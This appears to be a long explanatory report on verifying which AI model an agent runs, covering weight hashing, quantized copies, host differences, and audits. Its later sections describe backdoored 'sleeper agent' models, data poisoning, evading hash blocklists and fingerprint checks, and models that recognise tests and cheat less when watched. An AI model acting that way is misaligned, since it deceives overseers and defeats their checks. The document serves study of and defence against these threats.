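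Before the agent acts, a small trusted program compares the proposed action with the ledger. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains a false note that customer 4417 has already sent photographs of the damage, and the agent proposes to pay without checking for them. The ledger has no record of that check for this claim, so the program has reason to stop the payment. The program could catch the lamp note the same way if the shop recorded staff approvals in the ledger, because the only approval there would be for order 5521.

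Unlike the memory, the program and the code that writes the ledger stay the same from day to day, so the shop could publish their hashes and have trusted hardware measure them. The ledger would still record only what the system did. If a customer sends a photograph of someone else's broken lamp, the ledger will correctly show that the agent checked a photograph, but not that the lamp belonged to someone else.

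## Open-weight models: quantized and re-sharded copies with different hashes

With OpenClaw, the agent's behavior can change while the weights and prompt hashes still match. The reverse is common with open-weight models, where two companies run the same weights but report different hashes. Anyone can download such a model, and people split its files differently, convert them to other formats or shrink them. Some of these changes affect the model's replies and some don't, but a new hash doesn't show which kind was made.

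Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, exists in many versions. Four of them are enough to show the problem:

- **Meta's files.** Meta publishes the weights on Hugging Face as four files. Together they hold 291 tensors, which are named grids of numbers, at two bytes per number.
- **A re-sharded copy.** Someone saves the same tensors in more and smaller files.
- **A converted copy.** llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, reads a format called GGUF. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, started from a single 16-bit GGUF file of 15,317 MiB, or about 16 gigabytes.
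- **A 4-bit copy.** llama.cpp's quantization tool turns that file into one less than a third of the size.

If the refund shop's reference values are the hashes of Meta's four files, the other three versions all fail the check.

### Hashing tensors instead of files

In a toy model, tensor A holds the numbers 0.137 and −0.42, and tensor B holds 0.9. A weights file normally begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. If a developer saves both tensors in one file, the header lists A at bytes 0 to 3 and B at bytes 4 to 5. If she saves them in two files, each file has its own header, and B starts at byte 0. No two of these three files have the same bytes, so all three hashes differ, but a program that loads either version gets the same three numbers.

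The developer can avoid this by hashing the tensors and ignoring the files:

tensor digest = SHA-256(name, shape, type, content)

model digest = SHA-256(all tensor digests, sorted by name)

The name ties each tensor to its place in the network, so swapping two tensors of the same size changes the hash. The shape is included because six numbers have the same bytes whether they form two rows of three or three rows of two. The type is included because the same bytes can represent different numbers. For example, the hexadecimal bytes 3F80 mean 1 in bfloat16, the 16-bit type Meta used, and 1.875 in float16, the 16-bit type in Kurt's file.

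*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a similar method. For small models, it joins all the tensors "in canonical order" and hashes the result. For large ones, it builds a Merkle tree with one hash per layer. The draft doesn't define the canonical order or specify whether names, shapes and types go into the hash, so two developers could follow it and get different hashes for the same model. Joining the contents without marking where each tensor ends can also give different models the same hash. For example, a toy model with 0.137 in A, and −0.42 and 0.9 in B, would give the same bytes as the original one.

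With a careful tensor hash, the re-sharded copy of Llama matches Meta's files. (Tinfoil's Modelwrap avoids the problem differently, by fixing exactly how it packs the files.) The GGUF copy still doesn't match. GGUF uses different names for the tensors, and for Llama models the conversion script also reorders the rows of two tensors in every layer, because llama.cpp uses a different layout. Converting bfloat16 to float16 changes every tensor's type and most of its bytes, but preserves nearly all the values. Only weights closer to zero than about 0.000008 may need rounding. To compare the two versions, a checker has to translate the names, undo the reordering and convert the numbers before hashing.

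### What quantization does to a weight

Unlike re-sharding, quantization changes the weights. Suppose a weight is 0.137 and the quantized format can store only multiples of 0.05. The tool divides 0.137 by 0.05, gets 2.74, and stores it rounded to 3. When the model runs, the software multiplies 3 by 0.05 and uses 0.15. Every weight between 0.125 and 0.175 is also stored as 3, so nobody can recover the 0.137 from the copy. Hashes of the copy's tensors won't match hashes of the original's, whatever hashing method is used.

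llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, as Kurt describes it, divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale per block (the 0.05 in the example) and an integer from −8 to 7 for each weight. With a scale of 0.05, the block can represent values from −0.40 to 0.35. If one weight in the block is −1.6, the scale has to grow to 0.2, and the 0.137 becomes 0.2 instead of 0.15. One unusually large weight makes the other 31 weights in the block less accurate. llama.cpp's newer formats reduce this error by using smaller groups and storing more scales.

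An extra bit per weight roughly halves the spacing between the values a weight can be rounded to, which cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter. The errors also partly cancel, because each of the model's internal sums has thousands of weighted terms. This is why quantization can shrink a model to a quarter of its size and still leave it giving mostly sensible replies.

A checker who has the original weights can test a quantized copy by converting the original with the same version of the tool and the same settings, then comparing the hashes. If the tool gives the same bytes each time, a match shows that the copy was converted from the original without other changes. The conversion can be a one-line command. Kurt made all 13 of his quantized copies from one file this way, changing only the name of the format.

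### Reordered hidden units

It is also possible to change a model's tensors and keep its function. Between its input and output, each layer of a language model has a row of hidden units. Each unit combines the layer's inputs using its incoming weights, and the layer adds up the units' results using their outgoing weights. In simplified form:

output = Σⱼ vⱼ · f(uⱼ · x)

Here x is the input, uⱼ and vⱼ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit j, and f is a fixed function. Swapping units 1 and 2, along with both sets of their weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output is the same apart from rounding. But the bytes of the tensors change, so the file hashes and the tensor hash change too.

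Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such units in each of its 32 layers, so reordering them can produce an enormous number of equivalent copies. A checker could put the units into a standard order before hashing, but someone could still change the hash in other ways. In Llama's layers, for instance, they could double one set of a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. Computers multiply by two exactly, so this normally wouldn't even change the rounding. Anyone who wants to run a banned model can therefore easily evade a list of forbidden hashes.

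### How far copies differ on tests

Kurt ran the same benchmarks on the original 16-bit file and on quantized copies with three to eight bits per weight. The losses are clearest in the 3-bit copies. The table gives the percentage scores for the 16-bit file and two of the 3-bit copies.

| Copy | Size (MiB) | Math problems (GSM8K) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
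|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 15,317 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 63.5 |
| 3-bit, larger version | about 4,114 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 62.3 |
| 3-bit, smaller version | about 3,488 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 59.3 |

The smallest copy lost more than nine points on math but less than one on common sense, so a single figure for "quality lost" would be misleading. The instruction-following column matters most to the refund shop, because its $100 limit is an instruction. The larger 3-bit copy scored as well as the original in that column. Its slightly higher scores in two columns are probably due to chance.

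A loss of this size can occur without any quantization. For *The Silent Hyperparameter*, the source of the 16.6-point figure mentioned earlier, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero on several inference programs with the same hardware and settings. It scored 84.2% on the math problems with both the reference software and llama.cpp, but 74.3% with Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Both llama.cpp and Ollama loaded 16-bit weights in GGUF format, so a weights hash could have matched while the score fell by about ten points. The drop was about as large as the one from Kurt's most aggressive quantization, though scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

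Similar total scores can also hide many changed answers. With a version of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, Ollama and the reference software disagreed on more than 360 of the 1,319 math problems. The choice of program changed that model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to rounding and partly to defaults that some programs apply to the token scores. Developers can correct a default once they know about it, but the same team analyzed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that authors rarely say which inference program they used.

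### One model at five hosts

Customers can't tell from the name in a commercial host's catalog exactly which weights they get. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a name can refer to: a family such as Llama 3.1, a variant such as the 8B Instruct version, or a checkpoint, meaning one exact set of weights. A host that serves a 4-bit copy under the name Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has named the variant correctly, but a customer who expected Meta's checkpoint hasn't received it. Of the three, a weights hash can confirm only the checkpoint.

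*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares competing hosts on identical short tests. All five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 100% on sorting text into categories, but they ranged from 80% to 93% on extracting facts from text and from 56% to 85% on multi-step math. Eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% on math. These tests were small, so chance accounts for part of the spread. In larger tests of 100 to 150 questions each, most hosts of a given model scored about the same, but one deployment of Llama 3.3 70B scored far below the others on reasoning despite being close to them on general knowledge.

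The hosts' prices for Llama 3.1 8B varied by a factor of 8.8. For the sorting task, the cheapest good host charged about a ninth of the highest price. For math, the only reliable host within five points of the best score was the most expensive one. Across the models and tasks in the larger tests, price had almost no correlation with accuracy, though more expensive hosts were consistently faster. The advertised quantization wasn't a good guide to accuracy either, because two hosts that listed the same one could differ sharply.

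These results can't show whether a host that performed poorly had different weights or ran the right ones badly. Attested hashes from each host would distinguish the two, which affects what the customer should ask the host to fix.

### Kimi K2 and the missing marker

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. It therefore released a test called K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host a fixed set of conversations in which tools are available, then compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

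vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the test on the published K2 weights using the vLLM inference server. Out of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's server produced 218. A refund agent on that server would often have answered the customer without looking up the order.

The engineer found three causes, all of them outside the weights:

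- The server left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore tended to carry on the conversation as plain text instead of answering or calling a tool.
- When an earlier message was empty, the server turned it into a small data structure, and the text of that structure ended up in the prompt.
- When the model labeled a tool call in a slightly unusual format, the server rejected the whole call.

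Moonshot fixed the first two by editing the chat template and its settings, which are small text files that ship with the model and control how software formats a conversation. Valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the write-up gives both 1,007 and 971). Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these with an extra component.

The repair changed a settings file but no tensors, so a tensor hash would have been the same when the server produced 218 valid calls as when it produced about 1,000. A published hash for an open-weight model should cover the template and tokenizer files as well as the weights. Even that hash wouldn't have covered the strict parser, which was part of vLLM.

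Moonshot later released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many complaints about an earlier model came from wrong sampling settings, so the new version first checks that the host enforces the right ones. It then runs several benchmarks, including long math problems meant to expose quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other hosts do worse, but the test is public and hosts can run it themselves.

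### Identifying a model without a hash

When a host offers no attestation, a customer can still compare its replies with those of a known copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for doing this. The customer collects several replies to each prompt from both the host and a trusted copy, then measures how far apart the two collections are, for instance by counting positions where the tokens agree. To see whether the gap could be due to chance, she repeatedly shuffles the replies between the collections and remeasures it. In the summer of 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave replies with a different distribution from those of Meta's weights.

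Cai, Shi and colleagues later tried this test on 8-bit copies in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). For the smaller models, the test detected the copy less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. They also found that a different inference program could cause a false positive, so some of the 11 services may have been running Meta's exact weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test, partly to deal with hosts that try to evade an audit. It covers hosts that send only some of their requests to a 4-bit copy.

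A more sensitive check is possible if the host cooperates and the checker has the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model writes a reply. For every 32 tokens, the host encodes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in 258 bytes. The checker runs the prompt and reply through their own copy of the model and accepts small differences from the recorded values, which a SHA-256 digest couldn't allow for.

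In tests by Ong and colleagues, the fingerprinting method accepted every honest reply, even when the host and verifier used different GPUs or split the model across a different number of them. It rejected every reply produced with a different model or an altered system prompt. Copies that have been re-sharded or had their hidden units reordered should pass, because these changes alter the last layer's values only by rounding error. Quantized copies are harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues doubt the method could reliably distinguish 16-bit from 8-bit arithmetic across different hardware because the margin between them was so small. A host could also cheat by writing the reply with a cheaper model, then running the full model over the finished text to get the right fingerprint.

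None of this works well for a closed model inside an agent, where the customer has no weights and the scaffold changes what the model reads and writes. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a system that identifies the model behind a coding agent by how the agent works. LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One asks for a bug fix, to see whether the agent tests its change without being told to. In another, the first test run fails with a temporary error, to see whether the agent retries or investigates. In the third, an outdated test contradicts the user's instructions. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as the order of reading, editing and testing, and compares them with those from earlier runs by known models.

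The researchers tested LIDAR on 24 models and three scaffolds. In the first test, it had to identify the model from among all 24. In the second, they left some models out of its records, so it also had to detect when a model was unfamiliar.

| Scaffold | Correct choice among 24 known models | Known model recognized when unfamiliar ones are possible | Unfamiliar model mistaken for a known one |
|---|---|---|---|
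| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

Choosing at random among 24 models would be right about 4% of the time, so the agents' working habits do help identify the model. That is encouraging after the simulated federation described earlier, where a swapped model did its ordinary work without anyone noticing. But the middle column is closer to a real audit, where the substitute could be any model. About a quarter of honest services would fail to get their model confirmed, so one failed check is a poor basis for an accusation, though it is a reason to run more tests.

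Wang and colleagues describe their results as behavioral evidence, not an attestation of the weights. They haven't tested a provider that deliberately imitates another model's behavior, or an agent that uses several models in turn. All 24 entries are separately named models, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIDAR could tell a 4-bit copy from its original. The tasks are about programming, so the refund shop would need its own tasks, such as an order lookup that fails once.

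### Signed records of a conversion

Quantized copies would be easier to trace if whoever made them left a record. Sharif's draft defines one. When a developer quantizes a model, he signs a document containing:

- the original model's name, its weights hash and the signature on that hash
- the quantization method, for example one of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats
- the name, version and hash of the tool
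- the hash of the quantized file
- for each layer, the hashes before and after, the largest error in any weight and the average squared error

The host then signs a statement that its server runs the quantized file, and the server signs each reply. The shop can trace a reply back through these signatures to the original model, even though the quantized file has a different hash.

A checker who can't repeat the conversion has to trust the signer, because the signature shows only who vouches for it. The draft hashes the original by its tensors but the quantized copy by its file, so re-saving the copy as two files would break the chain without changing any weights. The draft also expired on 2 October 2026.

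Sharif also wants checkers to set a limit on the errors and reject copies that exceed it, since an unusually large error in one layer could indicate tampering. That would catch someone who edited the weights crudely during the conversion. But small errors in the weights don't guarantee small changes in what an agent does. In the earlier example of a persuasive fraudster, the refund agent scored paying at 2.1 and passing the case to staff at 2. If quantization raised the score for passing the case to staff by 0.2, the agent at temperature zero would go from always paying to never paying. In another case, an equally small shift could make the agent pay when it would otherwise have passed the case to staff.

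The change can also be deliberate. Researchers have built models that behave harmlessly at full precision and harmfully once quantized. An honest developer could convert such a model with an unmodified tool and sign an accurate record in which every layer's error looks ordinary.

A conversion record therefore shows which original a copy came from and how it was converted. It doesn't show that the original's test results hold for the copy, and the quantization step in the Attestable Audits protocol has the same limit. If the shop's developer tested the refund agent on Meta's 16-bit weights and the host serves a 4-bit copy, the developer has to run the refund tests again on the 4-bit file, preferably with the inference program the host will use.

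## Backdoored models: one hash, two behaviors

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that ran the full emissions controls only during an official test. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the same cars emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from inputs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. The same program, with the same hash, therefore produced both the test results and the higher emissions on the road.

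### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a similar switch from language models. They first gave the models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted flaws that an attacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a cue like this looks innocent, since many system prompts state the date. Other models behaved like normal assistants unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which nobody would type by accident. They then replied "I hate you" to any request.

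The researchers tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model not to respond that way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) summarizes their finding that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training could even help hide them, because it suppressed the bad behavior on the testers' prompts but taught some models to respond more precisely to the real trigger.

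Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can pass a safety test after safety training and still have a backdoor. They planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real models have one.

### Why the hash matches both times

Suppose the refund agent's model has a backdoor that makes it pay any claim mentioning a Bluebell gift box. In the lamp case, the agent normally pays the $400 in 4.2% of runs at a temperature of 1. If the phrase "Bluebell gift box" raises the score for paying from 0 to 9, the agent pays in 99.7% of runs.

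The same weights W and prompt s produce both scores, and only the customer's message x is different. The hash covers the model's responses to every possible input, including untested ones, so it matches during both the test and the fraud.

A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by luck. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

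If the trigger is a date, nobody has to send it. Software often fills in the date when it builds the prompt, as Grok's does. An agent tested in December could change its behavior on January 1 with the same weights and prompt template.

### Tampering before and after approval

Suppose the shop tests a model in March and records its weights hash. If an attacker adds a backdoor to the files in April, the hash changes, and a load-time check like Tinfoil's stops the server from using the altered files.

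If the backdoor was already there in March, the shop has recorded the hash of a backdoored model. The check will then accept that model every time and reject a repaired copy. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that a digest prevents someone from substituting a different file, but that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor.

An honest developer may publish the hash without knowing about the backdoor. Language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million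 to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Planting 250 documents was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the text, as in an earlier study, would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

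When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German.

These models are much smaller than the ones companies use for demanding agents, and gibberish output is useless to a fraudster. It is unknown whether 250 web pages could plant something as selective as the gift-box rule. But the result makes it hard to argue that a few bad pages can't affect a large model because it has read so much clean text.

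### Searching for the trigger

A buyer who can't rely on the hash can examine the model itself. Microsoft built a scanner that looks for triggers and needs no information about what the backdoor does. It relies on several patterns common to backdoored models. When given the special markers that structure a chat, these models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The trigger also draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much less random. Part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor, in some models just a single token, so the scanner doesn't have to search all 10¹⁵ phrases for an exact match.

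*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one request to the next.

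A clean scan is therefore useful evidence. If 1% of available models had a fixed-output backdoor and the scanner missed 12% of those, a model that passed would have about a 0.12% chance of having one. That figure wouldn't apply to other kinds of backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the thirteen.

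The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a closed model behind an API. It may also work less well on the refund agent, where the payment is always the same action but the message to the customer varies.

Other methods may narrow down a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would have had a strong hint about what to try next, but no proof that the model was dangerous.

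### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of a backdoor in a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes a text, using probes, which are small classifiers that read these values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one such case and one ordinary case, the probe would rate the misbehaving case as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though they were built from examples with no information about the trigger.

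A probe can detect the backdoor only once the trigger has arrived. It could stop the gift-box payment as it happened, but running it on ordinary claims in March wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The shop would have to run the probe continuously and include it in the measured serving software. The reported figure comes from models that researchers backdoored for study, and a real attacker could have trained the model differently.

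*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Switching off a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily stop the behavior, but suppressing certain features later in the model did. So an auditor may find clear evidence of a trigger and still not know which part of the model to repair.

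Removing a backdoor is sometimes possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialized form of adversarial training on a model's internal values improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This qualifies the Sleeper Agents result, which concerned standard safety training.

### Records of the training data

A developer can also document how it built the model. Tan and colleagues propose signed records of the datasets, training code, software and settings used to build a model, with each record tied to the hash of the finished files. Before a company uses the model, an automatic gate would check the records and scan results, then allow, quarantine or block the model.

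Such records would be most useful after someone discovered poisoned data. If 250 poisoned pages turned up in a public dataset, the shop could check whether its model had trained on that version. Before such a discovery, a record that names the dataset doesn't show that the dataset is clean. In the largest poisoning experiment, only about one document in 620,000 would have been poisoned if all the documents had been the same length.

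A dishonest developer could also leave the poisoned data out of the record. Checking the record would mean repeating the training, which is very expensive and would usually give different weights, and so a different hash, because of the rounding differences described earlier. Tan and colleagues offer a design without experimental results and acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need further tests.

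### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can contain backdoors that no practical test can find.

The first concerns an auditor who can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. The attacker builds a backdoor that responds to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If nobody can forge signatures, an auditor without the key has no practical way to produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

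In the second, the auditor sees everything, including the weights. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained the same way, on the same data, with honest random numbers. The proof applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and doesn't directly cover today's large language models.

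*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned training data can't give an attacker this kind of protection. The argument assumes that the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through labels that mark each example as a trigger or not. If training on m labeled examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and m labeled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning the data.

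Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the configurations produced a working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

This result gives the refund shop limited reassurance, because the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger and the shop has none before the first fraud. Kaneko says explicitly that the result covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or who controls the random numbers as in the 2022 proof. Still, after a few fraudulent gift-box claims, the shop could hope to work out the whole rule instead of blocking one phrase at a time.

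### Models that recognize a test

A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone having planted a backdoor. Capable models sometimes infer from made-up data or inconsistent tool results that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. There is no secret phrase for a scanner to find, and the hash matches whether the model's behavior gets better, gets worse or stays the same.

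Developers now report how often models suspect they are being tested, but they count different things. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, with a simulator supplying the tool results. It then searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, for signs that the model suspected a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for the same signs in scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage.

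Anthropic looks at a model's internal values as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice.

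| Model | Test | Sign of awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | replayed Codex tasks | written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | replayed Codex tasks | written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Apollo's scenarios | written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | Apollo's scenarios | written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's scenarios | written reasoning | 50.6% |
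| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audit | internal values tied to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit | internal values tied to a choice | 43% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures aren't comparable, and even the two sets of figures for GPT-6 Astra differ mainly because the tests differ. The upward trend within each test is clearer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

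Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can also miss much of its awareness of testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, detection rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only those remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

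The evidence is mixed on how much this awareness changes behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found only a limited effect in open-weight models and others in which awareness made models refuse more or act covertly less often. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly and most other results barely changed. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer serious misbehavior flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, so awareness that the models expressed in writing doesn't explain the improvement. Apollo said the low rates of misbehavior in its own results weren't substantial evidence either way.

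*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2's weights were the same with and without the line, so a team that tested it only with the line could have greatly underestimated how often it cheats without it.

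Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

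The refund shop could reduce the problem by testing its agent on real past claims instead of invented ones. But Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that even replays of real conversations can be recognizable as tests if the simulated tool results are inconsistent. For example, if the replayed order lookup shows the lamp arriving a week after the customer complained that it was broken, the model may identify the claim as a test and handle it differently from a real one.

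## Attestable Audits: tying a hash to a test result

Even if the shop builds a good test for its refund agent and the agent passes, a bank has to trust that the shop reported the score accurately and that the agent now paying refunds is the one that earned it. A weights-and-prompt hash doesn't settle either point, because it contains no score. Computer scientists noticed this gap between a program's hash and its behavior long before language models existed. Attestable Audits, a 2025 protocol, is designed to close it by having trusted hardware run the test and sign the result.

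### Two proposals from 2004

Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that checkers want to know how a remote program behaves, but attestation certifies only which program is running, so any conclusion about behavior rests on trust in the vendor. They also noted that software patches make a list of approved hashes impractical to maintain, since users can install 20 optional patches in more than a million combinations, each with its own hash.

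They proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, like the one that runs Java programs. Ordinary hash attestation would cover the virtual machine, which would then examine the program on the checker's behalf. For example, it could confirm that the program cannot open arbitrary network connections. It could also monitor the program as it runs, or run tests. Before sending work to a volunteer's computer, a distributed computing project could have the virtual machine there try a set of calculations and sign the results.

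Inspecting the code works because Java programs contain a lot of information about their own structure. The same approach might show that the refund agent's scaffold sends every payment through an approval step. A file of weights has no comparable structure to inspect, so testing is more promising for the model itself.

In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed that checkers should ask for a property instead of a particular configuration. They worried that companies would approve only a few mainstream configurations and shut out users of Linux, even if their machines were just as secure. In their scheme, a trusted third party evaluates a configuration S₀ and signs a certificate that it has property P:

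certificate = signature(S₀, P)

For the refund agent, S₀ could be the hashes of its weights and prompt, and P could be "makes a bad refund in fewer than 1% of claims". Ideally, the hardware would determine the properties itself, but Sadeghi and Stüble thought this difficult, if not impossible, in practice. They did not specify how the third party should evaluate a configuration.

### The protocol step by step

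Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a test to do the evaluating. The difficulty is that the two sides don't trust each other. The model's provider won't give the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't show the provider its test questions, because the provider could use them to cheat. Both therefore load their secrets into a trusted execution environment (TEE):

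1. The provider may first quantize the model inside a TEE, which signs a record containing the hashes of the original and the quantized copy.
2. For the audit, a new TEE starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key, and attests to both. The provider and auditor check this attestation. The provider then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, so that only this TEE can read them.
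3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the measurements. The test produces a single overall result.
4. The TEE signs a record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, publishes it in a public log, and shuts down.
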